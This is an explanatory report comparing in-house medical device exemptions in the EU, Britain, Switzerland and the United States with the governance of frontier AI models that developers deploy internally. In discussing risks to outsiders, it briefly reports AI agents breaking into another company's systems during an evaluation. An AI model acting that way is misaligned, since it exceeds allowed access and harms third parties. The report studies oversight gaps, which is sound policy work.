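# In-house medical AI exemptions as a precedent for governing internal deployment of frontier AI

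## What do in-house medical tools and internally used AI models have in common?

Medical device law mostly applies once a maker sells a product or supplies it to someone else. Hospitals and laboratories also build tools, including software, for their own use, and the law regulates these less strictly. An *in-house device* is a medical device that a health institution makes and uses only within itself. Artificial intelligence (AI) companies similarly use new models internally before any customer gets them, and may never sell some of them. This practice is called *internal deployment*, and many AI rules also apply only from release. The medical exemptions are decades old, so people writing rules for internal deployment can study how they turned out.

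### A hospital and an AI company

The first example is a hospital that builds a model to predict sepsis and runs it only on its own patients. Sepsis is a runaway reaction to infection that damages organs, and treatment works better the earlier it starts. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that sepsis kills about 11 million people a year.

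Duke University Hospital in North Carolina built such a tool, called Sepsis Watch. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) reports that in 2016 the hospital's team looked for a validated machine-learning model that could predict sepsis in adults arriving at the emergency department, found none, and built one from Duke's own data. The system pulls new data from the patient record every five minutes and recalculates each patient's risk every hour. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team reads the list and calls the emergency physician about every patient at high risk. Patients go onto the treatment list only after the attending physician confirms the case.

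Such tools may save lives. The University of California San Diego ran its own sepsis model, COMPOSER, in its two emergency departments, and Boussina and colleagues compared the 705 days before the launch with the 145 days after it. In the later period, 9.5% of sepsis patients died in hospital, against a statistical projection of 11.4% without the tool. This is better evidence than most hospital software has, although the study had no randomised control group, the team was evaluating its own model, and only one of the two sites showed a significant fall in deaths.

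The hospital in the example built its model, uses it on its own patients, and gives it to nobody else. Real cases are more complicated. COMPOSER's developers also used patient records from Emory University, according to *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups*. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that researchers later tested Sepsis Watch on records from four emergency departments at another health system, Summa Health. Duke's team also worked with regulatory officials to make sure that Sepsis Watch counted as decision support for clinicians rather than a diagnostic device. That classification is a separate ground for falling outside device law.

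The second example is an AI company that uses an unreleased *frontier model*, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, for its own research. Staff let the model read and change the company's code, start training runs and analyse the results, and some of that work goes into the next model. Using AI models to design, train, test or improve other AI models is called *automated AI research*.

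Outsiders know little about how extensively AI companies use their own models internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) collects what companies had announced or inadvertently revealed. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adds a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI had generated roughly 90% of the company's internal code, and OpenAI's stated goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Nearly all of this information comes from the companies or their staff, and outsiders cannot check it.

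The internal version of a model may also differ from the one customers eventually get. Kwon and Casper note that developers often do research with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and that an internal system can have permissions no customer receives, such as running code on company servers.

### Why product law waits for a sale

*Premarket review* is an assessment that a product must pass before anyone may sell or use it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices itself. In the European Union, the main law is *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually known as the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). It covers software that the maker intends for diagnosing, predicting or treating disease, which clearly includes a sepsis model. The maker must show that the device meets the regulation's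 safety and performance requirements, and must include clinical evidence. For all but the lowest-risk devices, a *notified body*, an independent organisation designated for the task, checks this evidence and the rest of the maker's case. The maker may attach the CE mark and sell the device only after completing these steps.

Lawmakers have mostly chosen the sale of a product as the point at which legal duties begin. One reason is that sales are easy to detect, because they leave advertisements, contracts and customs declarations, and an inspector who has doubts about a product can buy one. A sale also has a date. European law treats each unit of a product as entering the market once, and the unit must meet the rules in force on that day, so the maker knows when the paperwork has to be finished. Probably the most important reason is that a sale exposes strangers to the product. Buyers usually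 know only what is on the label, while people who build a tool for themselves know its weak spots and live with the consequences.

A *release-triggered rule* is one whose duties begin when the maker sells or supplies the product to someone outside the organisation.

European law distinguishes between *placing on the market* and *putting into service*. Placing on the market means making a product available to others in the Union for the first time, whether or not they pay. Ownership, possession or some other right has to pass from one party to another. A company that makes a product for its own use therefore doesn't place it on the market, unless the law for that kind of product includes own use, as some laws do, including those on machinery and measuring instruments. Putting into service means the first use of a product for its intended purpose, which can include use by the organisation that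 made it. For example, a factory that builds a press for its own use still has to meet the machinery rules.

In *The new blue eu updates key blue guide to products laws* (2022), the law firm Cooley observed that the European Commission's guidance on product law seemed to treat supply to a company's own employees as placing a product on the market, while still stating that products made for own use are not placed on the market. These two positions would conflict for an AI company whose only users are its employees.

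Under the older EU directives, a device that a health institution made and used on its own premises did not count as put into service, and the institution had no duties under the directives. *Health Institutions*, a one-page summary from the British device regulator, contrasts this with the MDR, which does treat such a device as put into service but lifts most of its requirements from institutions that meet a list of conditions. Europe thus replaced the pure release trigger for hospital-made devices with a conditional exemption.

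### Where internal deployment begins and ends

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper use nearly the same words and add that the system must be operational, meaning that it performs tasks and produces value rather than still being built.

At Duke, development and testing ended and use began on 5 November 2018, when the hospital switched the tool on for clinical work. Before that, the team validated the model's predictions on live patient data during what it called a silent period.

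The AI company may have no such date. Suppose its engineers try a new model on some old bugs in March to see how good it is. In May they let it fix new bugs, with a person checking each change. By July the whole team depends on it, though no one ever decided to deploy it. Kwon and Casper think this is the normal pattern. They add that the same task can be both real work and a test, because the company learns about the model by using it. A legal line drawn too early would therefore burden ordinary research, while one drawn too late would let a company call everything research.

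The other boundary is easier to draw. Release to selected customers is external deployment, even if the company doesn't announce it or charge for it. The International AI Safety Report, from which Stix and colleagues take their definition, counts supply to private customers as external, and the European concept of supply suggests the same. Similarly, a hospital that gives its sepsis model to another hospital is no longer keeping the model in-house.

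### How a release-triggered rule misses both tools

A simple rule of this type might require an independent body to assess a model before its developer first supplies it to anyone outside the organisation.

The software influences patients' care, but the hospital does not supply it to anyone, so the assessment is never required. The hospital could run the model on every emergency patient for ten years without anyone outside the hospital having examined it.

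The AI company is in the same position while it only uses the model internally. If the company uses the model to build a successor and then retires it, nobody ever assesses it. If the company releases the model after six months of internal use, assessors examine it only then, and they may see a version with more safeguards and fewer permissions than the one staff used.

The trigger also tends to appear in the definitions that later duties depend on. The European Union's device regulation defines an incident as a malfunction of a device "made available on the market", and a manufacturer as someone who markets a device under their own name. Under a literal reading, a hospital that supplies nobody is not a manufacturer, and its software cannot have incidents. AI bills contain similar wording. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, defines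 deployment as release or access "outside the custody of the developer", so its ban on non-compliant deployment does not apply to a model that stays in the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper, who analyse the bill, trace such gaps to assumptions from product regulation that development is finished before deployment starts and that the risk comes from use by outsiders.

### Three questions for the comparison

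When an organization uses a tool without selling it, the reasons for waiting until a sale to regulate are no longer enough to decide whether the tool should be regulated. That decision depends on who is exposed to the tool, who else oversees it and what the regulator can see.

The people exposed to a hospital's in-house model are patients, who did not choose it and may not know that it exists. There are many of them, though all at one institution. Almost 40,000 adults came to Duke's emergency department in six months of 2018. At an AI company, the first people exposed are employees, who at least know what they are working with. Outsiders can still be harmed, because an agent with network access can reach other people's computers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. An internal model can also harm outsiders more slowly, by introducing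 a flaw into its successor that reaches everyone who uses the successor. Relatedly, Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of external deployment because it shapes which products appear later and how soon.

The hospital looks better on the second question. The nurses and physicians who work with its model have their own professional duties to the patient. They can overrule the model, and they often learn within days whether it was right. Users, researchers, journalists and competitors also watch a released AI product, whereas only the developer's own staff watch an internal model, and their employer gains from speed. Stix and colleagues note that it is good practice for an engineer to review AI-written code, but they warn that AI systems may come to produce code faster than people can review it.

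In both cases, the regulator knows little beyond what the organisation tells it, unless the law requires the organisation to disclose more. A health regulator at least knows that the hospital exists and what kind of work goes on there. For AI, Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which the regulator needs to know how capable a model is, or how the company uses it, to establish that a rule applies, but can demand that information only once the rule applies. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where inspectors work on site, and with new drugs, where companies must submit trial protocols before they test on people.

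The medical exemptions offer a record of what happened once organisations relied on them, including whether hospitals kept to the conditions, whether regulators checked, and whether patients came to harm. No legislature has to follow them when regulating AI. Writers on internal deployment have made little use of this record. Stix and colleagues list medical devices among the industries they surveyed, but give most of their attention to pathogens, chemicals and pesticides. The parallel between a sepsis model and an unreleased frontier model is therefore an inference from two separate bodies of law and practice. It looks strongest in regulatory oversight, because both regulators depend on what they are told. It is weaker in other respects, because a hospital's mistakes fall mainly on its own patients, in front of clinicians who can notice them.

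## What must a European hospital do to use a device it built itself?

Unlike the older directives, the MDR counts a hospital-made device as put into service. It then exempts the device from most of its requirements if the hospital meets all the conditions in Article 5(5). A hospital that fails any of them is in roughly the same position as a company selling a device. Its device needs a CE mark unless another special route is open, such as the one for clinical investigations.

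The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/746* (2017), usually called the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR), uses the same method as the MDR for in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on blood, tissue and other samples from the body. The MDR's in-house conditions have all applied since 26 May 2021, but the IVDR's are taking effect in stages. The IVDR has applied since 26 May 2022, but an amendment that year deferred its conditions for in-house devices, according to the European Commission's *Medical Devices regulations* page. Most of these conditions took effect on 26 May 2024, but after a second postponement, the one about equivalent commercial tests will not apply until 31 December 2030.

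Article 5(5) is short, and most of the practical detail comes from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a group of member state representatives chaired by the Commission. MDCG's *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023) is not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the regulation means. But it is written partly for national regulators, so a hospital that departs from it should expect to explain why.

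### Who can use the exemption, and for what

If the hospital with the sepsis model were in the EU, it would qualify as a health institution because its main purpose is to care for patients. Laboratories and public health institutes can also qualify, even if they never treat anyone, but gyms and wellness centres cannot. A software company that wrote an identical model would not qualify either. The exemption therefore depends on what kind of organisation made the tool as well as where people use it.

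The hospital must also have made the device, and MDCG reads "made" broadly. The term includes combining two products into a new one and modifying an existing device so much that it becomes a new one. Article 5(5) also applies when a hospital changes a product's intended purpose, for example by running a model CE-marked for adults on children or by diagnosing patients with software sold only for research.

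### The conditions one by one

The hospital may not transfer the sepsis model to another legal entity. The old directives also restricted where a device could be used, but MDCG now accepts remote use of software as long as no other legal entity gets access to it. Several hospitals in different towns can form one legal entity if they share an organiser, a quality system and a health care strategy, and a single hospital building can contain several legal entities. The exemption also limits use by patients themselves. If the hospital turned its model into an app in which patients entered their temperature at home, MDCG would no longer count it as in-house.

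The hospital must make and use the device under an appropriate quality management system, meaning written procedures and responsibilities for keeping the work up to standard. MDCG expects the system to cover management responsibility, risk management, manufacturing, traceability and monitoring, among other things. For the sepsis model, this would probably include rules on who may change the model, how the team tests a change and how it can later tell which version scored which patient. Under the IVDR, a hospital's laboratory must also comply with EN ISO 15189, a standard for medical laboratories, or with national rules. MDCG warns that complying with the standard is not enough by itself, because the standard does not cover how a laboratory manufactures a device.

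The condition most likely to trouble a hospital is that it must justify in its documentation that no equivalent device on the market can meet the specific needs of its patient group at the appropriate level of performance. "The market" here means CE-marked devices available in the hospital's own member state. MDCG points to the MDR's technical, biological and clinical criteria for judging equivalence, such as whether two devices work on similar principles and serve similar patients with the same disease. In one of its examples, commercial kits measure the hormone oestradiol well enough in healthy women, but women with breast cancer who take aromatase inhibitors need a more sensitive method, so a laboratory may build one.

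The sepsis team could make a similar case if every commercial model had been built for adults and the hospital treated children, or if the commercial models missed too many cases among its patients. It could not rely on price alone, because MDCG excludes devices that an institution makes for economic reasons without a clinically relevant one. A hospital arguing from performance will need figures for its own model and the commercial one on comparable patients, which may be hard to get for a product it hasn't bought.

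The hospital must give its national regulator (the "competent authority" in EU law) information about the device on request, including its reasons for making, modifying and using the device. According to MDCG, the regulator can ask for design, safety and performance data when the device goes into service. Once the device is in routine use, the regulator can also ask about incidents, complaints and corrective actions.

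The public gets much less information. The hospital must publish a declaration with its name and address, the details needed to identify the device, and a statement that the device meets the regulation's safety and performance requirements. The declaration must also list any requirements the device does not fully meet, with a reasoned justification. MDCG's template is a table with one row per device, showing its risk class, its intended purpose and any requirements it does not fully meet. A patient could learn from this that the sepsis model exists and what it is for, but not how often it is wrong.

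The hospital must also keep a file to support the declaration. The file must describe the manufacturing facility and process, the design, the performance data and the intended purpose in enough detail for the authority to check the safety requirements. The hospital must then make sure that what it builds matches the file. These terms can also be applied to AI models, though they fit physical devices better. The file for the sepsis model would plausibly cover the training data, the software, the threshold for an alert and the results on the hospital's own patients. MDCG wants institutions to evaluate and document critical changes to a device, so the hospital would be expected to update the file if it retrained the model. The IVDR is more lenient and requires this file only for tests in class D, its highest risk class, unless a member state extends the requirement.

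The hospital must also review its experience with the device in clinical use and take all necessary corrective actions. This is the only condition that directly concerns what happens to patients once the device is in use. MDCG recommends a written procedure for collecting performance data and handling incidents. If the model began to miss cases after the hospital changed its patient record system, such a procedure should reveal the problem, though the regulation does not set how often the hospital must review the device.

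Finally, the exemption does not cover devices that an institution manufactures on an industrial scale. Neither regulation defines "industrial scale". MDCG treats it as a case-by-case judgement about volume, commercial aspects and the manufacturing process, and adds that an institution should not make more devices than it expects to need. These criteria are hard to apply to software, because one copy can score every patient. The nearest guidance concerns laboratories, where a large number of patient samples does not by itself make a test industrial. By the same reasoning, a sepsis model that runs on tens of thousands of emergency patients a year could still be in-house.

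### What still applies and what falls away

The hospital must meet the relevant general safety and performance requirements in Annex I of the MDR, as a company must. It has to run a risk management system for as long as it uses the device and keep weighing the benefits against the risks, including risks to staff and risks from mistakes in use, such as a nurse misreading the patient list. It must also design the device to perform as intended and give users the instructions they need to work with it safely.

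Most of what falls away is the machinery by which a company proves to others that it has met these requirements.

| Duty under the MDR | Company that sells a sepsis model | Hospital that uses its own |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and performance requirements | Must meet them | Must meet them, or publicly justify any gap |
| Quality management | Must cover a prescribed list of topics | Must have an "appropriate" system |
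| Clinical evidence | Prescribed clinical evaluation, with follow-up after sale | Performance data in its own file |
| Notified body | Checks all but the lowest-risk devices | No role |
| CE mark and registration | Required | Not required |
| Serious incidents | Must report to the authority | No duty in the MDR, though national law may add one |
| Cover for liability claims | Required | Not required by the MDR |

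Manufacturers and hospitals have very different duties to report incidents. According to the UK Government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023*, current EU law gives manufacturers 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if a patient has died or seriously deteriorated, and 2 if there is a threat to public health. If the hospital's sepsis model failed and a patient died, the MDR would require the hospital to correct the fault, but not to tell anyone outside.

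The exemption keeps most of the safety standard but drops the outside check. The authority sees a hospital's file only if it asks, and it can only ask about devices it has heard of. The EU text creates no central list of in-house devices, so the authority would have to search hospital websites for the declarations. Hospitals may well keep to the standard anyway, since they have their own strong reasons to avoid harming patients.

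Member states can close some of this gap. Article 5(5) lets them demand further information, inspect institutions, and restrict the manufacture or use of any specific type of in-house device. Some have set up ways to learn which institutions make which devices. Ireland's regulator accepts notifications from institutions, according to its page, also called *Health Institutions*. Slovenia has a registration procedure under its national law, described in *Health institutions manufacturing in-house devices for their own use*, a page from its regulator, JAZMP.

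### A neighbour asks for the model, and a company starts selling one

Suppose a neighbouring hospital asks for a copy of the sepsis model. If both hospitals belong to the same legal entity, the first can install it there. Otherwise, sharing the model breaks the first condition, even if no money changes hands and both hospitals treat the same kind of patient. MDCG states that a device cannot be in-house if anyone uses it outside the institution's legal entity at any time in its life. On a strict reading, the first hospital would lose the exemption for its own use as well.

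The first hospital may still share a description of how it built and uses the model with its neighbour, because MDCG does not regard a written protocol as a device. The neighbour could then train its own version and meet the conditions itself. This duplicates work, but it also forces the neighbour to test the model on its own patients, which is a sensible precaution with a tool trained on another hospital's records.

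Alternatively, the neighbour could send over its patient data and get back risk scores. Laboratories do something similar, since MDCG allows institutions to share patient samples and results, but it expects the institution that made the device to read the results. An hourly alert on a screen in another hospital looks more like use of the software than like a laboratory report. A paid online service would face a further obstacle, because Article 6(2) of the MDR requires a device used commercially to provide a diagnostic service online to comply with the full regulation, even if nobody has placed it on the market. The safest course for a hospital that wants to supply others is to seek a CE mark.

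Suppose that two years after the launch, a company obtains a CE mark for its own sepsis model. The hospital does not have to switch its tool off. MDCG says a later product does not undo a justification that was valid when manufacture began, but the hospital should keep watching the market and regularly review its justification. If the commercial model proves at least equivalent and meets the patients' needs at the appropriate level, the hospital should start moving to it, though MDCG gives no deadline.

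The argument for such a rule is that patients should get an independently checked device if one exists that serves them equally well. The rule also protects companies that have paid for the check from competition by hospitals that have not. But a hospital may have to give up a model that its staff understand and can adjust, and take on the risks of switching. The hospital also makes the comparison itself, so a team that is proud of its model can keep finding differences unless an inspector questions them.

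### The effect on the AI Act

The in-house exemption also matters under the EU's AI Act, which imposes its heaviest duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 6(1) is one route into that class. According to MDCG's *FAQ on Interplay between MDR/IVDR and the AI Act* (2025), which the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board also endorsed, it applies when the AI system is a medical device or a safety component of one, and device law requires a notified body to assess it.

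The hospital's sepsis model meets the first part of the test because it is a medical device, but not the second, because Article 5(5) leaves no role for a notified body. The FAQ therefore lists in-house devices as not meeting the conditions of Article 6(1). A company that sold the same model would very probably need a notified body, which would make its model high-risk, even though the two programs could be identical and expose patients to the same errors. The AI Act's test depends on whether device law requires a notified body, so device law's in-house exemption carries over.

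The hospital's model is still subject to the AI Act. According to the FAQ, the Act's bans on certain practices and its transparency duties do not depend on how device law classifies a product. The Act also separately lists high-risk uses, including the triage of emergency patients. A sepsis model used to set the order in which staff see patients might be high-risk on that ground, even if Article 6(1) does not make it so.

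The Digital Omnibus on AI has amended the AI Act since the FAQ appeared. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a note from the law firm Cuatrecasas. It does not seem to have changed the position of in-house devices. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, says that the Omnibus does not affect the format of conformity assessment for medical AI and keeps the MDR and IVDR in the same part of the Act's annex. A commentary on the provisional deal, published on Mondaq, describes a narrower definition of "safety component". That change concerns the first part of the test and could only remove devices from the high-risk class. The main effect for commercial medical AI is that high-risk duties are now due to start later, on 2 August 2028, as MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter*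 reports.

### Britain and Switzerland

Great Britain kept rules based on the old directives after leaving the EU. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency's *General information on the Health Institution Exemption*, updated in January 2026, explains that British law exempts only in vitro diagnostics. The institution must use the test on the premises where the test was made or in the immediate vicinity, and must not transfer it to another legal entity. Neither condition depends on whether a commercial alternative is available.

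British law contains no exemption for any other devices, including software. But the MHRA's earlier guidance allowed hospitals to rely on one, and the agency now tells them to treat the exemption as covering all devices if they meet the same two conditions and follow its leading practice guidelines. It intends to put this into regulations later. A British hospital with a sepsis model therefore depends on MHRA policy, which the agency could revise without going to Parliament.

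MHRA's *Illustrative examples* includes cases similar to the sepsis model. An antibiotic dose calculator qualifies for the exemption if a National Health Service trust develops it and only the trust's own staff use it on its premises. If members of another organisation in the same building use the hospital's software, the full device rules apply. The agency is considering whether to allow transfers between legal entities and use in patients' homes, since much care now happens outside hospitals.

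Switzerland follows the EU much more closely. Its ordinance, reproduced in Lawbrary's *Medical Devices Ordinance*, counts an in-house device as put into service, applies the EU's safety requirements and adopts conditions (a) to (h) of the MDR by reference. It also excludes manufacture on an industrial scale. A Swiss institution must also notify the regulator, Swissmedic, before first using the device. Swissmedic need not approve or examine the device before it is used, but it knows from the first day that the device exists. An EU authority may not know this unless national law provides for it.

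### The proposed revision

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission published its *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025), which would amend both device regulations and loosen the in-house conditions. The most important change would, according to the UK Government, let an institution transfer an in-house device to another legal entity if this served patient safety or public health. The proposal would also drop the condition that no equivalent product is on the market, but only for in vitro diagnostics. The safety and performance requirements would remain.

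*Healthcare and Life Sciences*, an overview by the law firm Gleiss Lutz, adds that institutions would have to give the authorities less information. Laboratory specialists have broadly welcomed the plan. The European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine (EFLM), whose members run many of the laboratories that would benefit, issued a position statement that counts the end of the equivalence test, the new freedom to transfer devices, and recognition of laboratories' existing quality systems among the key improvements.

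The hospital that built the sepsis model could then be allowed to share it with the neighbouring hospital, but the duty to watch for commercial rivals would remain. The effect would depend largely on who decides whether a transfer serves public health. If the hospitals decide for themselves, a popular model could spread through a country without any notified body reviewing it. The people who built the model would then no longer be the ones monitoring its use, and their local knowledge is one of the better reasons to trust an in-house tool.

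The proposal is not yet law. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the European Parliament would vote in December 2026. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on 3 December, supporting some flexibility for in-house devices. The committee also wants to remove overlaps between the AI Act and device law, while ensuring that health institutions have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. Parliament and the member states' governments must still agree on a common text, and early in 2026 the UK Government expected adoption in the second quarter of 2027.

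## Why do in-house tests and hospital-built software in the United States mostly escape premarket review?

A *laboratory-developed test* (LDT) is a diagnostic test that a single clinical laboratory designs, makes and uses. For decades the FDA maintained that device law covered these tests but mostly didn't apply it to them. American laboratories therefore owe their exemption to the agency's practice, rather than to an article of law that lists conditions, as European hospitals do. When the FDA tried to start applying device law more broadly to LDTs in 2024, a federal court ruled that it lacked the power. The law is less settled for software that a hospital writes for itself. A 2016 statute takes some of this software out of device law, and it is unclear how much of that law binds a hospital for the rest.

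### The tests of 1976

Congress created the modern American system of device regulation in the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. The law sorts devices into three classes by risk. Makers must generally register, list their products and report serious problems, and they need the FDA's approval before selling the riskiest devices. The definition of a device lists kinds of things, from "instrument" and "machine" to "in vitro reagent, or other similar or related article", with no reference to who makes them.

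The FDA took this to include tests that laboratories made for themselves, but it used *enforcement discretion*, a regulator's choice not to enforce requirements it believes apply. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests* (2024), the rule that tried to end the arrangement, explains the original reasons. Laboratories in 1976 made most of their tests in small volumes for local patients, often for rare diseases. Specialists ran the tests by hand, using components that suppliers could legally sell for clinical use. The doctors who read the results worked in the same institution and cared for the patient.

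These circumstances gave patients some of the protection that regulation would provide. A pathologist who ran a test by hand could notice an odd result and ask the treating doctor about it. Small volumes limited how many people a bad test could hurt, and the FDA already had some control over the components.

The FDA never relaxed the rules for every test. It continued to expect compliance for tests that screen blood donors for infections, because an error can put infected blood into a patient. It also didn't exempt tests for declared public health emergencies or tests sold directly to consumers. For consumer tests, the FDA reasoned that no health professional would be there to explain the result.

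### A national business within one laboratory

A laboratory could keep the exemption even after the reasons for it no longer applied. The test had to be designed, made and used within a single laboratory, but that laboratory could test samples sent from anywhere in the country. The FDA's definition did not limit how many tests a laboratory could run, and the laboratory did not have to show that no commercial test was suitable, as European laboratories eventually will.

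By 2024, according to the FDA, many of these tests came from corporations that marketed them nationwide and ran them in large volumes. The tests often relied on complex instruments and software, and doctors used them to screen for common diseases or choose cancer treatments. Some laboratories also sold tests as LDTs that they had not designed, made and used within a single laboratory, which went beyond the exemption the FDA intended.

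The FDA did not know exactly how many tests existed because laboratories did not have to list them. In an economic analysis that the Texas court later cited, it estimated that there were nearly 80,000 existing tests from almost 1,200 laboratories, with about 10,000 new tests a year.

### Three attempts to end the exemption

In 2014 the FDA published draft guidance that would have phased in enforcement over about nine years, starting with the riskiest tests. Laboratories and pathologists objected that testing was part of medical practice and that an agency could not make such a change through guidance. In November 2016, shortly after the presidential election, the FDA said it would not finalise the guidance and would let the new administration and Congress consider the matter.

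Congress then worked on the Verifying Accurate, Leading-Edge IVCT Development (VALID) Act, which would have put commercial test kits and LDTs into one new legal category and given the FDA express authority over both. The bill came closest to passing in December 2022, when negotiators left it out of the year-end spending bill. Sponsors reintroduced it in 2023, but neither chamber passed it. While Congress was working on the bill, the FDA's parent department announced in August 2020 that the agency would need formal rulemaking before it could require premarket review of LDTs. The next administration dropped that policy in November 2021.

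The formal rule came on 6 May 2024. It added ten words to the definition of in vitro diagnostic products: "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory". The larger change was a plan to end enforcement discretion in five stages:

| Time after publication | What the FDA would begin to expect |
|---|---|
| 1 year | Reports of serious problems and corrections, and complaint files |
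| 2 years | Registration, listing of tests, labelling and rules for clinical studies |
| 3 years | The remaining quality system requirements |
| 3½ years | Premarket review of high-risk tests |
| 4 years | Premarket review of other tests that need it |

The order made sense for a regulator that didn't know what was on the market, because the FDA would have had problem reports and a list of tests well before the first applications for review were due.

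The proposed rule drew more than 6,500 comments, and the final rule made large concessions. Tests already on the market could stay without premarket review, and without meeting most of the quality requirements, if laboratories made only limited changes to them. Tests that a hospital system's laboratory ran to meet an unmet need among the system's own patients got similar treatment. The FDA also planned not to require its own review of tests approved by New York State's laboratory programme, and not to enforce the rule against military and Veterans Health Administration laboratories. Simple manual tests like those used in 1976 would keep their full exemption. Citeline's *It's Official* noted that academic medical centres had hoped for an exemption of their own but did not get one.

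The FDA estimated that the rule would cost about $1.29 billion a year over 20 years and bring about $3.51 billion a year in benefits, mostly by reducing harm to patients from faulty tests. Both estimates were very uncertain, with costs ranging from $566 million to $3.56 billion and benefits from $990 million to $11.1 billion. Laboratories would have paid most of the costs, while most of the benefits would have gone to patients who would not have known that a better test had prevented a wrong diagnosis.

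Laboratories disputed that patients would benefit from the rule. AABB, an association for blood banking and transfusion medicine, had joined a coalition against it. AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025) repeats the main objections, that the rule could have burdened laboratories financially, held back innovation and made care worse. Care could get worse if, for example, a hospital drops a test for a rare disease because an application costs too much, since its patients may then have no test. The FDA accepted part of this argument when it wrote the concessions for existing tests and unmet needs.

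### A product or a professional service

The American Clinical Laboratory Association and the Association for Molecular Pathology sued. On 31 March 2025, the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas set the rule aside, five weeks before its first stage was due to begin.

The central question was whether a laboratory-developed test is a device. The laboratories called it a service, in which a doctor orders the test, trained staff carry out a procedure on the sample, and the laboratory sends back information. The staff use instruments and reagents that are devices, but the laboratories argued that this doesn't make the whole test a device, just as using a scalpel doesn't make an operation one.

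In response, the FDA first cited the statutory definition of a device, which does not distinguish between kinds of maker. The FDA argued that many laboratory tests use the same materials and technology as commercial kits, work on the same scientific principles and serve the same patients. A company that packages such a test as a kit must comply with device law. On the agency's reading, a laboratory that assembles the same components into its own test system has also made a device, even if it does not package the system as a kit.

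The court agreed with the laboratories. It read the definition as covering physical products and held that a laboratory's testing service is not one. It also relied on the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), in which Congress had put laboratory oversight under a different agency. The court thought it unlikely that Congress would have done this without mentioning the FDA if device law already covered laboratories' tests.

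According to AAB, a laboratory trade association, a coalition of laboratory groups also argued in a supporting brief that an entire industry could not plausibly have been openly breaking federal law for decades. The FDA's position did imply that the industry had been doing so, since the 2024 rule states that offering a test without meeting the applicable requirements is illegal even where the agency chooses not to act.

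The timing also hurt the FDA. For forty years, courts had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice with *Loper Bright* in June 2024, less than two months after the FDA published its rule. *District Court Strikes Down FDA's LDT Rule, Opens the Door for Challenges* (Bradley, Deschauer and Ballingrud, 2025) describes the Texas judgment as another application of that decision.

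The FDA did not appeal, so no higher court has reviewed the reasoning. On 19 September 2025 the agency removed the ten words, a step that FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025) calls "ministerial" because the court had already cancelled the rule. The same document restates the earlier estimates in 2024 dollars, counting the rule's costs as savings and its benefits as losses. By these estimates, cancelling the rule saves about $1.44 billion a year and forgoes benefits of about $3.72 billion. The agency adds that the ranges overlap, so the rule's costs might have exceeded its benefits, and that the figures leave out any effect on innovation.

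### What laboratory certification checks

An LDT is still subject to CLIA. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs public health insurance, administers CLIA. A laboratory that develops its own tests needs a certificate for "high complexity" testing. It must employ qualified staff, control the quality of its work and accept regular inspections. Before it reports results from its own test, it must also establish that the test measures accurately and consistently when the laboratory runs it.

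That last requirement concerns *analytical validity*, which is whether a test correctly measures what it is meant to measure. *Clinical validity* is whether the measurement accurately indicates something about the patient's health. A laboratory could measure a blood protein perfectly and sell the result as a sign of early cancer even though the protein is unrelated to cancer. CLIA does not require anyone to review clinical validity before the laboratory offers the test. FDA premarket review covers both kinds of validity for moderate-risk and high-risk tests.

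Under CLIA, regulators also oversee laboratories one at a time, which makes a flaw common to many of them hard to find. The FDA gives the example of biotin, a vitamin supplement. Problem reports from several manufacturers showed that high doses distorted the results of certain tests. The FDA used its database to identify the affected commercial tests, and their makers redesigned them. Laboratories' own tests weren't in the database, so the agency couldn't tell which of them had the same flaw. It wrote in 2024 that some laboratories might still be reporting wrong results because of biotin.

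New York's health department goes further than CLIA by reviewing many laboratory-developed tests before laboratories may use them on samples from the state. This shows that a government can review such tests in advance without the FDA, though patients elsewhere benefit only if their laboratory also serves New York.

### Software that a hospital writes for itself

CLIA does not cover the hospital's sepsis model, because the model is not a laboratory test. The first question is whether the model is a device.

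In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some decision support software from the definition of a device. FDA's latest guidance on this exclusion is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To qualify, software must meet four criteria. The first, set out in Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), rules out software that analyses a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from equipment that acquires signals. The second and third limit the software to working with medical information and to supporting a health professional's decisions. Under the fourth, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the maker must intend the professional to be able to review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

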